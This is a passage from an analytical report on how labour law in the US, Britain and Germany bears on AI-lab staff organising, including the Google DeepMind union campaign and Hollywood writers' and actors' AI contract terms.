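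The Court held that First National had to negotiate over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay, but not over the closure itself. It weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business, and thought management might need speed, flexibility and secrecy. It gave "product type and design" as an example of a decision with only an indirect effect on employment.

A demand that a developer not train a model concerns product type and design, so the developer almost certainly has no duty to negotiate over it. Workers have only a slightly stronger claim to bargain over which customers the developer serves. First National's decision concerned a single customer and eliminated every job in the bargaining unit, but the Court still found no duty to bargain over it. Google's decision to supply the Pentagon does not directly eliminate any jobs, so the case for bargaining over it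 is weaker.

A contract clause that bars an employer from selling to a named customer may be illegal. Section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act bans most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop doing business with someone else. Congress added the ban in 1959 to stop unions from using one employer against another. It is uncertain how courts would apply it to a moral objection or to a government customer, but if Google promised its union not to sell cloud services to a named defence company, that company could probably challenge the promise.

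A right to refuse work looks much more like a mandatory subject of bargaining. The clause would set what work a company can assign to an employee and when it can discipline them. The U.S. Supreme Court described work rules as almost entirely a matter between employer and employee. A developer could object that staff would control its products if enough of them used the right. The union could reply that the company could still give the work to someone else or hire people who will do it.

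In its 1964 Fibreboard decision, the US Supreme Court required a company to negotiate before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. The same work continued in the same plant, and the company's aim was to cut labour costs. In 1981 the Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation. A developer that replaced researchers with AI agents would be doing something similar to the company in Fibreboard, although it could argue that automating research changes the direction of the whole business. A union might therefore be able to demand negotiations over how a developer uses a model internally, but not over whether it trains or sells that model.

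Even on a mandatory subject, the employer does not have to agree to the union's proposals. It must meet the union, provide relevant information and consider the proposals in good faith. If it still refuses, the union has to decide whether to strike.

### Replacing strikers

In the Mackay Radio case of 1938, the Supreme Court said that a company may hire permanent replacements for strikers and keep them when the strike ends. The strikers technically remain employees. The Board later decided that they have a right to be considered for vacancies as these arise, but a vacancy may take years to arise. If workers strike to protest the company's violations of labour law, the company must give them their jobs back.

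This rule has done a lot to discourage strikes by workers whom employers can replace quickly. It matters less to researchers with scarce skills, though it would matter more if AI agents made those researchers easier to replace.

Strikers risk more if Section 7 does not cover the subject of their strike, because the company can then dismiss them without having to find replacements. The Borg-Warner rule does not stop an informal employee group from striking over a customer, since the group has no duty to bargain, but its members could lose their jobs for doing so.

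### When a British strike is lawful

A British union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The unions at Google DeepMind asked for recognition on these subjects. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be outside the scope of bargaining.

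Britain, unlike the United States, does not tie the right to strike to the subjects an employer must negotiate. Strikers usually break their employment contracts, and a union that calls a strike could be sued for causing the breach. Section 219 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it is pursuing a trade dispute and has followed the rules on ballots and notice. Under section 244, a trade dispute must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. If the dispute does not, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike, which the court sometimes does within days.

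The British case closest to the DeepMind campaign is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977). BBC staff, whose union opposed apartheid, threatened not to transmit the football Cup Final to a satellite over the Indian Ocean because viewers in South Africa could receive the broadcast. The Court of Appeal stopped them. It found no dispute about their terms of employment, because the union had only told its members not to do the work.

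Lord Denning, one of the judges, then suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term that "our members are not bound to take part in any broadcast" that South Africans might see. If the BBC had refused to negotiate, he said, that might have been a trade dispute.

This suggests a fairly simple strategy for AI staff, which is to demand the right to refuse military work instead of demanding an end to the military contract. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved Denning's remark in 1982. But in another case that year, Lord Cross warned that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by insisting that the employer put the union's demand into contracts. The union in that case had made a shipowner pay into a welfare fund for seafarers.

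Parliament also tightened the law in 1982. When the court decided Hearn, a trade dispute needed only to be "connected with" employment. Telephone engineers failed the stricter test soon afterwards, when they refused to connect Mercury, a new private company, to British Telecom's network. Their union said that competition threatened jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly about government policy. According to a summary of a later case, *In re P (a minor by his mother and litigation friend)*, a mere connection with employment is no longer enough.

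A strike with a political background can still be lawful. The Law Gazette reports that, in a dispute over Westminster council's plan to transfer staff to a private company, the Court of Appeal found that the union was mainly concerned with how the plan would affect its members' employment. By contrast, Mercury's opponents lost because the court did not believe that jobs were their main concern.

The best precedent for a right to refuse is a 2003 case about teachers. A school excluded a disruptive pupil, an appeal panel reinstated him, and the head told the teachers to teach him. They voted 26 to 0 for industrial action. The pupil's side argued that the teachers were disputing one instruction, not their terms of employment. According to *P v NASUWT*, by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions, the House of Lords rejected this argument as too narrow. Lord Hoffmann said that "a dispute about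 what the workers are obliged to do" concerns terms and conditions.

DeepMind engineers whose manager told them to adapt a model for weapons would be in a similar position to the teachers, but most of their colleagues have never received such an instruction. The union would therefore probably have to ask for a general clause on their behalf, and Google would then cite Lord Cross and argue that the clause was a pretext for ending its contracts. The union has made this argument easier by saying publicly that the campaign began with concerns about the Israeli and US militaries.

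A judge might reasonably ask whether the union would end the strike if Google granted the clause but kept the contracts. If it would, the dispute is about what staff have to do; otherwise, the union's real objection is to the customer.

The wording is difficult too, because DeepMind's models have many uses. A clause limited to projects built specifically for a military customer would be easier to defend in court, but it would be a weaker safety constraint because it would affect few people and leave the Pentagon free to use Gemini. A clause that let researchers refuse any work that might improve a model the military uses could cover most work on Gemini, and would look more like an attempt to control Google's business.

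The table applies US and British law to some other demands. Few of these questions have come before a court in an AI case, so several answers are predictions.

| Demand | Must a US employer negotiate with a recognised union? | Could a British union lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train this model | No | Probably not |
| Do not sell to this customer | No, and a signed promise may be illegal | Probably not |
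| A right to refuse weapons work | Probably | Probably, if the clause is the main aim |
| No discipline for raising safety concerns | Yes | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Probably not | Probably not |
| Severance pay when AI replaces staff | Yes | Yes |

A British court can stop a union from calling a strike, but it cannot order an individual employee to work. An employee who refuses alone may still be dismissed for disobeying an instruction, which is why a contract term protecting the right to refuse is worth having.

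### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everybody at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Meta could not lawfully have started collecting keystrokes at a German office with a works council just by announcing the programme.

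However, the power covers only AI that lets the employer monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see how they used it, so the works council had no right to block it. Employers must still inform the council when they plan to use AI at work, and since 2021 the law has made it easier for the council to bring in an outside expert at the company's expense.

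A works council has no comparable power over what a company makes or whom it sells to. In larger companies, management must discuss production and investment plans with a committee of employees, but then decides alone. The law does give employees a say over how these decisions affect them. If a plan leads to mass redundancies, for example, the council can obtain compensation for the people affected but cannot stop the plan. The council may not call a strike either.

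Employees have some formal influence over strategy through the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's senior managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, staff and unions fill half the seats. But the chair has a second vote to break a tie, and the shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree on who it should be.

German courts have also given individuals a limited right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a pharmaceutical company who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug because they believed armies could use it to keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, but may dismiss the employee if it has no other work for them. A large AI developer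 would find it hard to show that it had no other work for a researcher.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026, Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded AI staff should organise without seeking formal recognition. Two employees acting together can already have Section 7 rights, so he suggested they could start by putting up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union". If that sounded too hostile, they could call themselves a research council. He said the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff was already helping interested people.

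He is right that neither the name nor a majority matters for this purpose. He also recommends that staff who trust their managers organise as a way to give the company more options, but those staff would have to keep some distance from the company. US law forbids employers to control or fund a labour organisation, so a research council that management set up to discuss working conditions could be illegal.

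Alexander thinks staff can present many safety demands as demands about working conditions, such as whistleblower protection, audit requirements, and the staffing of safety teams. He also includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because it would automate researchers' own jobs.

Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Protection from dismissal is clearly a working condition. Staffing is one when a safety team is overworked, but a claim that the company needs 20 more people to test a model properly is mostly about the model. Audits are even harder to connect with employment. Alexander accepts that staff could not rely on the argument that human extinction would worsen their working conditions, because it would not harm them more than anyone else.

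Automation is probably the best issue to start with, since it could attract colleagues who do not worry about catastrophe. But if workers present it as a demand about jobs, a company can settle it by promising not to lay off any researchers for three years, and continue to automate research as quickly as before. That might satisfy members who joined to protect their jobs, but those who joined for safety would have gained almost nothing.

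Alexander does not think the legal details matter much. He argues that if a dozen leading researchers threaten to leave, the company will want to negotiate regardless of the law. Good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and firing a group of them during a strike would make national news. OpenAI's staff did not need labour law to force Sam Altman's return in 2023.

Scarcity is much less help to the first few people who try to organise. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026 without stopping its work, and Alexander himself says a union might have made the company more careful. Section 7 is most useful before a group has grown too large to fire, but it works slowly. The Board can order a company to reinstate someone and pay lost wages, but it cannot impose a fine, and for most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases. A researcher whose visa depended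 on the job would gain little from an order issued two years later.

The employees who are hardest to replace tend not to be the ones the law protects. A famous research director may be irreplaceable but lack protection because they count as a supervisor or manager, while a junior engineer has full legal rights but is easier to replace. An employer would find it harder to act against an organisation that includes both than against either alone, although involving supervisors can create legal problems.

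### Agreements between staff of rival laboratories

The most ambitious part of Alexander's proposal is that staff at competing developers could agree to slow down together. He imagines OpenAI ordering researchers to build a looped transformer, a model design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. In this scenario, Altman says Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not, so OpenAI's organisers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also strike over the design. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead.

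Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build it. He hopes such a deal would give the rest of the industry a standard to follow, or even start an international pause.

Competing companies that made this deal themselves could break US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Workers have an exemption, without which a union that stopped members from undercutting one another's wages could look like an illegal cartel. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

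The Allen Bradley case of 1945 shows how a union can lose its exemption from antitrust law. An electrical workers' union in New York City had agreements under which local contractors bought equipment only from local manufacturers that employed the union's members, and the manufacturers sold only to contractors that also employed them. The arrangement brought higher wages for the union's members and higher prices for customers. The Supreme Court said that the union could have pursued its aims alone, but not by helping businesses shut out their competitors.

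In the Pennington case of 1965, a small coal company accused the mineworkers' union of agreeing with large mining companies to impose the same wages on small companies, whether or not the small companies could afford them. The US Supreme Court held that a union may decide independently to ask every employer for the same terms, but it loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one group of employers to impose those terms on their rivals.

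So it matters a great deal who proposes the slowdown. If staff at OpenAI and Anthropic each decide to demand a right to refuse work on unmonitorable models, they have a reasonable claim to the exemption. If OpenAI's managers encourage their staff to obtain a matching promise from Anthropic's, the arrangement starts to look like the one in Allen Bradley. A contract in which OpenAI accepts the limit on condition that the union imposes it on Anthropic would resemble the one in Pennington. An agreement becomes harder to defend the more it substitutes for one between the companies, yet Alexander presents these deals as a way round executives whose "hands are tied".

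The subject of an agreement matters as well as the parties to it. On the day it decided Pennington, the Court allowed a Chicago butchers' union to negotiate limits on the hours when shops sold fresh meat. The restriction affected customers, but it was closely related to the butchers' working hours. A ban on a model design has no such obvious connection to researchers' hours or duties.

Alexander acknowledges that his example may be borderline legal. He would still welcome such attempts, because he expects the publicity to be good, the penalties to be weak and the court case to last longer than it takes to develop AGI. He may be underestimating the penalties, because someone harmed by an antitrust violation can claim three times their losses, and serious violations can be crimes. Prosecutors seem very unlikely to charge researchers for declining to build a dangerous model, but a company that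 lost billions of dollars might sue the researchers' organisation.

US law also restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company because of a dispute with another. In January 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association told its members not to handle Soviet cargo, to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Allied International, which imported Soviet wood products, could no longer bring them through ports where the union's members worked. It sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott was illegal. The dockworkers had no dispute with their own employers or with Allied, and the Court held that their political motive did not make the boycott lawful.

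AI researchers who refuse to build something for their own employer differ from the dockworkers because their dispute is with that employer. Google engineers who stopped running cloud servers for Anthropic until it cancelled a training run would be closer to the dockworkers' position. A strike against Google's Pentagon contract is harder to classify, because the staff would call it a protest against Google's decision and Google would call it a protest against US military policy.

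Two months after the Allied ruling, the Supreme Court ruled for the union in another case about the same boycott. An employer in Florida wanted a court order to make dockworkers load a ship bound for the Soviet Union. The Court refused because a 1932 law prevents federal judges from issuing most such orders in labour disputes, including political ones. An American employer may therefore win damages for an illegal boycott years later without being able to stop it at the time. This partly supports Alexander's point about slow courts.

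British law would make his plan harder. A union generally has no legal immunity if it calls on workers at one company to strike in support of a dispute at another, so DeepMind's London staff could not lawfully strike in support of workers at Anthropic. To strike lawfully, they would need a trade dispute with Google.

AI staff face far less legal risk if they ask the government to impose the slowdown. Pennington also established that people do not violate antitrust law by jointly lobbying public officials, even if their proposal would reduce competition. "Pacing the Frontier" was such an appeal, so staff at rival developers could sign it without relying on the labour exemption.

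## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London are trying to form the first recognised union at a frontier developer. In November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on recognition disputes in Great Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of the workforce. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December.

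### From a members' vote to a formal application

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Staff joined United Tech and Allied Workers, the branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) that also recruits at Meta. In spring 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition.

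Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that only CWU members took part in the vote. Press reports do not give the number of members. The 98% result therefore shows that people who had already joined a union wanted Google to recognise it, which is not very surprising, and is little evidence of their colleagues' views.

On 5 May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a large general union, asked Google to recognise them jointly. Google had 10 working days to agree or start negotiating. According to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), Google replied on 19 May, rejecting voluntary recognition but offering talks through Acas, a publicly funded service that helps settle workplace disputes. The CWU called the talks a historic first, while Google called them "a standard next step".

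Google's description was more accurate, because the offer committed the company only to meeting the unions. The offer also postponed the legal process. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that it opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend, before the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee.

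The meetings left staff feeling that Google was not taking them seriously. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that the company sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith throughout. Both accounts could be partly true, because human resources staff are well placed to discuss pay and holidays with a union but could hardly have promised to cancel a Pentagon contract.

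The unions applied to the Committee on 12 November, almost six months after Google's refusal. The same day, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff and urged them to vote in a ballot that they expected in the coming months. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote "soon". Neither WIRED nor Steinhorn gave a date for the ballot or reported that the Committee had ordered one.

The same two unions had already made an application about Google's wider British business. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), dated 21 November 2025, concerns Google UK and does not decide the DeepMind application. The earlier case seems to have grown out of a campaign over more familiar grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and performance reviews. That campaign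 had evidently not won recognition by May 2026, when Google said it had no recognised union anywhere in its UK business.

### What the staff want

The best-known demand is that Google stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists three others: that Google restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

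Restoring the pledge would not necessarily end the military contracts. One employee told Computer Weekly that managers had repeatedly said the Israeli military used DeepMind's work only for administration. If that is right, Google could promise not to build weapons and still keep the Israeli military as a customer. The employee countered that administrative help still makes killing cheaper and more efficient. People who hold this view will accept only an end to the contracts, while colleagues who mainly fear autonomous weapons might settle for a pledge that outsiders could enforce.

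The right to refuse would protect individuals more than it would limit Google, which could usually give the work to somebody else. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that lets governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance.

The proposed ethics body is harder to assess because its effect would depend on its powers. If it could only advise, managers would still make the decisions. One DeepMind researcher suggested to Nolan that staff should have a seat in the company's ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even on the board of its parent company, Alphabet. This goes further than the published demand because it would give employees a vote, not just an outside opinion to cite.

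Staff also want Google to be more open about how it deploys its AI systems, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). They may also seek negotiations over AI's effect on their own jobs, including safeguards against layoffs caused by automation. Job protection could attract colleagues who have no objection to military work. It is also the demand closest to ordinary union business, because a British employer that plans at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult any union it recognises for the workers affected.

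### The proposed research strike

DeepMind staff around the world have considered what they call a research strike. Computer Weekly explains that they would stop work they expect to significantly improve core products, such as the Gemini assistant. They would presumably keep existing systems running, so customers would notice nothing at first. Google would suffer later if its rivals' models improved and Gemini did not.

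This is a sensible target, since researchers can still withhold improvements once a model is in use. But a two-week research strike would achieve very little, and staff would need to keep it up for months.

They would also find it difficult to prove that a research strike was happening. Experiments often fail, so a manager could not easily tell a striker from a colleague whose work was going badly. That makes taking part safer, but it also lets managers ignore the strike. To put pressure on Google, the organisers would have to announce the strike and show that many people had joined, which would give managers a better idea of whom to punish.

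Participants in a research strike could lose pay even if they did most of their usual work. In Britain an employer may withhold wages from staff who refuse part of their job, or all of their wages if it makes clear in advance that it will not accept partial work. Before calling a strike, a union would also need to hold a ballot and satisfy the rules on trade disputes. There is no sign that one has begun. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that staff had a lot of leverage but did not claim they were close to striking.

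### Who would be in the bargaining unit

Reports differ on the size of the bargaining unit. Nolan says around 1,000 staff, the CWU says over 1,000, and Steinhorn says 1,200. The first two figures may be rounded. Steinhorn may instead have counted the whole office, since she also calls it a "1,200 person office", while Bot Mutiny says recognition would cover roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles".

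Which staff the unit includes matters more than the exact number. If "product-focused" left out staff who do longer-term research, the unions would not bargain for some of the people Google would find hardest to replace. Those researchers could still join the union, since membership does not depend on recognition. Google and the unions can agree on the unit. If they cannot, the Committee decides, mainly on whether the proposed unit is compatible with effective management.

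### How recognition works after the 2025 Act

A union that applies to the Committee must first show that at least 10% of the proposed unit are members, which would be 100 to 120 people at DeepMind. Unions also used to have to persuade the Committee at this stage that a majority of the unit would probably favour recognition, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that test. The Act also allows ministers to lower the 10% threshold to as little as 2%.

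If most workers in the unit already belong to the union, the Committee can order recognition without a vote, although it may still call one, for example in the interests of good industrial relations. The DeepMind organisers expect a vote, which suggests they do not yet have a majority or do not want to rely on one.

The Act also removed the requirement that at least 40% of everyone in the unit support the union, so a union now needs only a majority of the votes. The table shows the difference for a unit of 1,200.

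| Turnout | Votes cast | Yes votes needed under the old rule | Yes votes needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 70% | 840 | 480 | 421 |
| 90% | 1,080 | 541 | 541 |

At 50% turnout, the old rule would have required four-fifths of voters to say yes. The change makes no difference once turnout passes 80%, because a majority of voters is then always more than 40% of the unit. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the office will vote. If turnout is only slightly above half, the new rule would help them a great deal.

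The procedure can be slow, even for a small group of workers. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled three weeks later on whether to accept the application (*Acceptance Decision*, 2025). But the ballot, which had 88 voters, did not close until 18 March 2026, ten months after the application, according to the Committee's *Recognition Decision*. The Committee then held back the result while it dealt with the union's complaint about unfair practices.

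At that pace, DeepMind's ballot would close in September 2027. It may well close sooner, since the unions no longer have to show that a majority is likely to support them. But Google could dispute the bargaining unit, and a unit of 1,000 or more gives it many grounds to do so. Delay is probably worse for the unions than for Google, because AI may make researchers easier to replace in the meantime.

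### Access to staff and the agreement with Prospect

Until recently, an outside union had no general right to enter a British workplace to recruit, and an employer usually did not have to let it in until the Committee had ordered a recognition ballot. The 2025 Act lets a union ask an employer for access to its workers, in person or online, to recruit and organise them. If the employer refuses, the Committee can decide the terms of access.

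Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other specialists, announced an agreement with Google on 2 November 2026, days after new UK rules took effect (Law360, *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*). The agreement lets Prospect talk to Google's employees across the UK about the benefits of joining a union (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

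Google gave up fairly little, since it might have had to grant access anyway. The agreement does not let Prospect bargain for anyone. This matters to the CWU and Unite because the Committee generally cannot accept an application if another union already has a recognition agreement covering some of the same workers. Recognising Prospect for DeepMind's staff could therefore have blocked their application. The access agreement does not block it, although Prospect may now compete with them for members.

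The new right is likely to help most at companies where a union has no members. DeepMind's organisers already work in the building and can email every colleague in the country, but they still have to persuade them. They have chosen to have no public leader, partly following the example of Serbia's student protest movement. This makes it harder for Google to single anyone out, but undecided colleagues may be less willing to trust organisers who will not give their names.

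### Google's position

Google has never said it opposes unions in principle, but in May it declined to bargain collectively over pay, hours and holidays, and told LBC it valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees. It also pointed out, correctly, that the workforce as a whole had not voted. When the unions applied to the Committee in November, Google spokesman Tom Hewett said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision and had listened to people who did and did not want a union.

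The organisers describe a less neutral company. They told Steinhorn that managers at first suggested unions were undemocratic, then dropped the argument when it persuaded nobody. By December they found managers "timid", which they attributed to the bad publicity over Liguori's resignation. Steinhorn also reports that Google was considering removing the lifelong ban on criticism from existing contracts, having earlier promised only not to enforce it. Her sources all support the union, so their account of managers' motives is not conclusive.

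Google defends the military contracts separately. In April its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to provide AI in support of national security, alongside other leading developers. She added that Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The company also says it weighs the benefits of its work against the risks before signing government contracts. On this view, staff are asking for safeguards that Google already has. The organisers reply that the company used to have a firmer pledge and removed it.

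Google's most important argument is that its business strategy is not subject to collective bargaining. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind's lawyers believe staff may negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

Google is right about what the law can force it to discuss. The unions seem to accept this, since they limited their formal request to the same three subjects. But the law also allows a company to bargain over other subjects. Google could agree to negotiate over a right to refuse, so its decision to treat such matters as out of scope is partly its own choice.

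### Rockstar, the Alphabet Workers Union and Meta

In November 2026, staff at another well-paying British technology employer, the UK studios of Grand Theft Auto developer Rockstar Games, voted heavily against union recognition.

Most of the staff who voted evidently did not want the union to bargain for them. Fear does not explain the result well, since the ballot was secret, although it may have kept people from campaigning openly. A year earlier, Rockstar had dismissed more than 30 staff, many of them union members, which might have been expected to win the union some sympathy. The company said they had shared confidential information, and their union accused it of union-busting.

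DeepMind could turn out differently, because its researchers have a specific complaint about what the company does with their work, and many seem to share it. But the Rockstar result suggests that activists' views may not represent those of the whole workforce. Only people who had already joined the union took part in the 98% vote at DeepMind, and a similar vote of union members at Rockstar would presumably also have looked overwhelming.

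In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union campaigns without recognition from Google. It admits contractors' staff as well as Google's own and can take up any subject, including military contracts, but Google can ignore its petitions.

Google has refused to bargain with the union over some of its members, even though the NLRB had certified the union, meaning that the Board had formally named it as those workers' representative. The Board's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026) names Google and the contractor Accenture as joint employers of the group. Google contested the certification. American employers often refuse to bargain in this situation because they cannot appeal directly against a certification. They have to wait for the Board to rule against their refusal and then challenge that ruling in court, which may take years.

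British law gives an employer less room for this. If Google and the unions could not agree on how to bargain after a yes vote, the Committee could impose a procedure, and a court could order Google to follow it. DeepMind's staff would therefore be more certain of a meeting than the US contractors, but no more certain of getting what they asked for.

Organising at Meta's London office is at an earlier stage. An organiser there hopes for 500 sign-ups, which would meet the 10% requirement to apply for recognition in any unit of up to 5,000 people. The union would still have to win the ballot. Meta's organisers may have an easier time afterwards, because their grievances are mostly about layoffs, monitoring and forced transfers. These are much closer to ordinary bargaining issues than an arms contract is, and they affect nearly everyone in the office.

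### What the ballot could decide

If DeepMind's staff vote yes, the CWU and Unite will negotiate for everybody in the bargaining unit, including people who voted no. Google will have to give the unions information they need for bargaining and allow their representatives time off for union duties. Google will not have to cancel a contract, restore the pledge or set up an ethics body. The vote will not authorise a strike, which would require a separate ballot and a lawful trade dispute.

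The unions could still gain some indirect influence over the military contracts. A ballot is much better evidence of what staff want than a petition, because everyone in the unit can vote in secret. If 800 of 1,200 people voted for a union whose organisers talk mostly about weapons, managers would have to take the possibility of a strike more seriously. A win by 301 votes to 299 would have the same legal effect but might reassure them. The lower threshold makes recognition easier to win, but recognition may therefore be weaker evidence of how many people would strike.

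The ballot is only on whether staff want these unions to bargain for them, so even a large majority would not show which demands they support. Some people may vote yes because they worry about automation and have no view on the Pentagon contracts. Others may oppose the contracts but vote no because they dislike unions or think one will slow research. If the unions win, they will have to find out which demands their new members would give up pay for.

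If staff vote no, the two unions will generally have to wait three years before applying again for the same group. By then AI may do much more of the research. Staff could still write letters, resign or collectively refuse work, and the CWU would keep its members, but Google could cite the result whenever staff claimed to speak for the workforce. A narrow defeat would leave them in a stronger position than a defeat as large as the one at Rockstar.

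The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy their methods. One organiser told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic tend to be unusually loyal to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that some have become interested in organising because they worry about corporate governance that would concentrate power. They would face the same difficulty as DeepMind's staff, since the law does not require a company to bargain over its governance either.

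## Unions in film, ports and other industries

Unions in other industries have gone on strike over AI and automation and won binding contracts on both. Most bargain with deployers, such as film studios, ports, newspapers and casinos, or with contractors that supply AI companies. Their contracts can restrict what an employer does with an AI model but do not bind the company that trained it.

Unions in these industries may still affect AI developers. If a studio promises not to replace actors with AI-generated ones, developers lose some sales. Workers who own something a developer wants, such as their voice or face, can refuse to supply it. A union can also make an employer pass the union's terms on to other companies. Under the actors' 2026 contract, a producer that transfers an actor's digital replica stays responsible for the union's protections unless the union approves the new owner's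 finances and the new owner accepts the protections in writing.

Lost sales are probably the weakest of these pressures. Developers sell to almost every industry, and few US workers have a union, so a developer that loses a unionised customer can usually find others without unions.

### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers in bargaining with an alliance of the major studios. Its members went on strike on 2 May 2023 over streaming pay, the size of writing teams and AI. The studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). The strike lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers, and the guild got its AI terms three years earlier than the studios had wanted.

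Those terms were mostly about money and credit. Under the 2023 contract, summarised in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated script counts as its first writer. Without this rule, a studio could have used a model to write a rough script and paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over is AI-generated. They cannot force a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees.

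The writers went almost five months without pay, but their contract did not ban training AI on commissioned scripts, which the studios own. The guild kept only the right to argue later that such training broke the contract or the law.

In 2026 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) tried to get its members paid when their work is used to train AI. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, as saying "there has to be some payment" for training. He accepted that the studios own the copyrights, but argued that writers have always received a share when a studio makes money by reusing their work.

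The Writers Guild of America (WGA) did not get a guaranteed payment for scripts licensed for AI training. Under its contract (WGA, 2026), a studio that grants such a licence must notify the guild in writing and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies that train commercial systems open to the public, so a studio could train its own private model on the same scripts without telling anybody. The studio's duty to notify begins when it grants a licence, so the guild may hear about a deal too late to change it.

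The WGA did not strike in 2026, and its priority was its health fund, which was running short of money, rather than AI. The contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more over its term, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The WGA says its negotiators accepted a four-year contract in return. The guild also agreed to cut the fund's costs. Writers will pay higher premiums, and from July 2027 they will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for cover, up from $46,759. Even so, 90% of those who voted approved the contract.

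Freeman and Medoff's account of unions predicts this kind of choice. Most writers need health insurance, while a payment for AI training would have been small or uncertain for many of them. The longer contract also delays the guild's next regular chance to bargain over AI until 2030, even though models change every few months.

The guild challenged developers more directly in October 2026, when it joined other entertainment unions in a court brief supporting the New York Times's copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the newspaper wins, developers may have to buy permission to train on scripts too. But they would generally buy it from the studios, so writers would still depend on their contract for a share of the money.

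### Hollywood actors

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023. According to the Authors Guild, studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day's work and use the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The studios denied that their offer was that broad.

The contract that ended the 2023 SAG-AFTRA strike made studios obtain an actor's consent before creating a digital replica. The Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) explains that a studio using a replica in an actor's place must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Shaan Sharma, a union board member who voted against the contract, called the consent requirement coercion because a studio could refuse to hire anyone who withheld consent. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, replied that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI,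 and that staying out longer would not have increased the union's leverage.

Both may be right, because a star can refuse a scan and keep the part, but an unknown actor probably cannot. The right to refuse that Google DeepMind's staff want could have the same weakness. It would protect current employees, but not applicants whom Google rejects because they seem likely to use it.

The 2023 contract did less about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters not copied from a particular person. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023), a producer had to notify the union and negotiate over payment before using one in a human role. If the producer broke the rule, the union could claim only money, so it could not stop the film.

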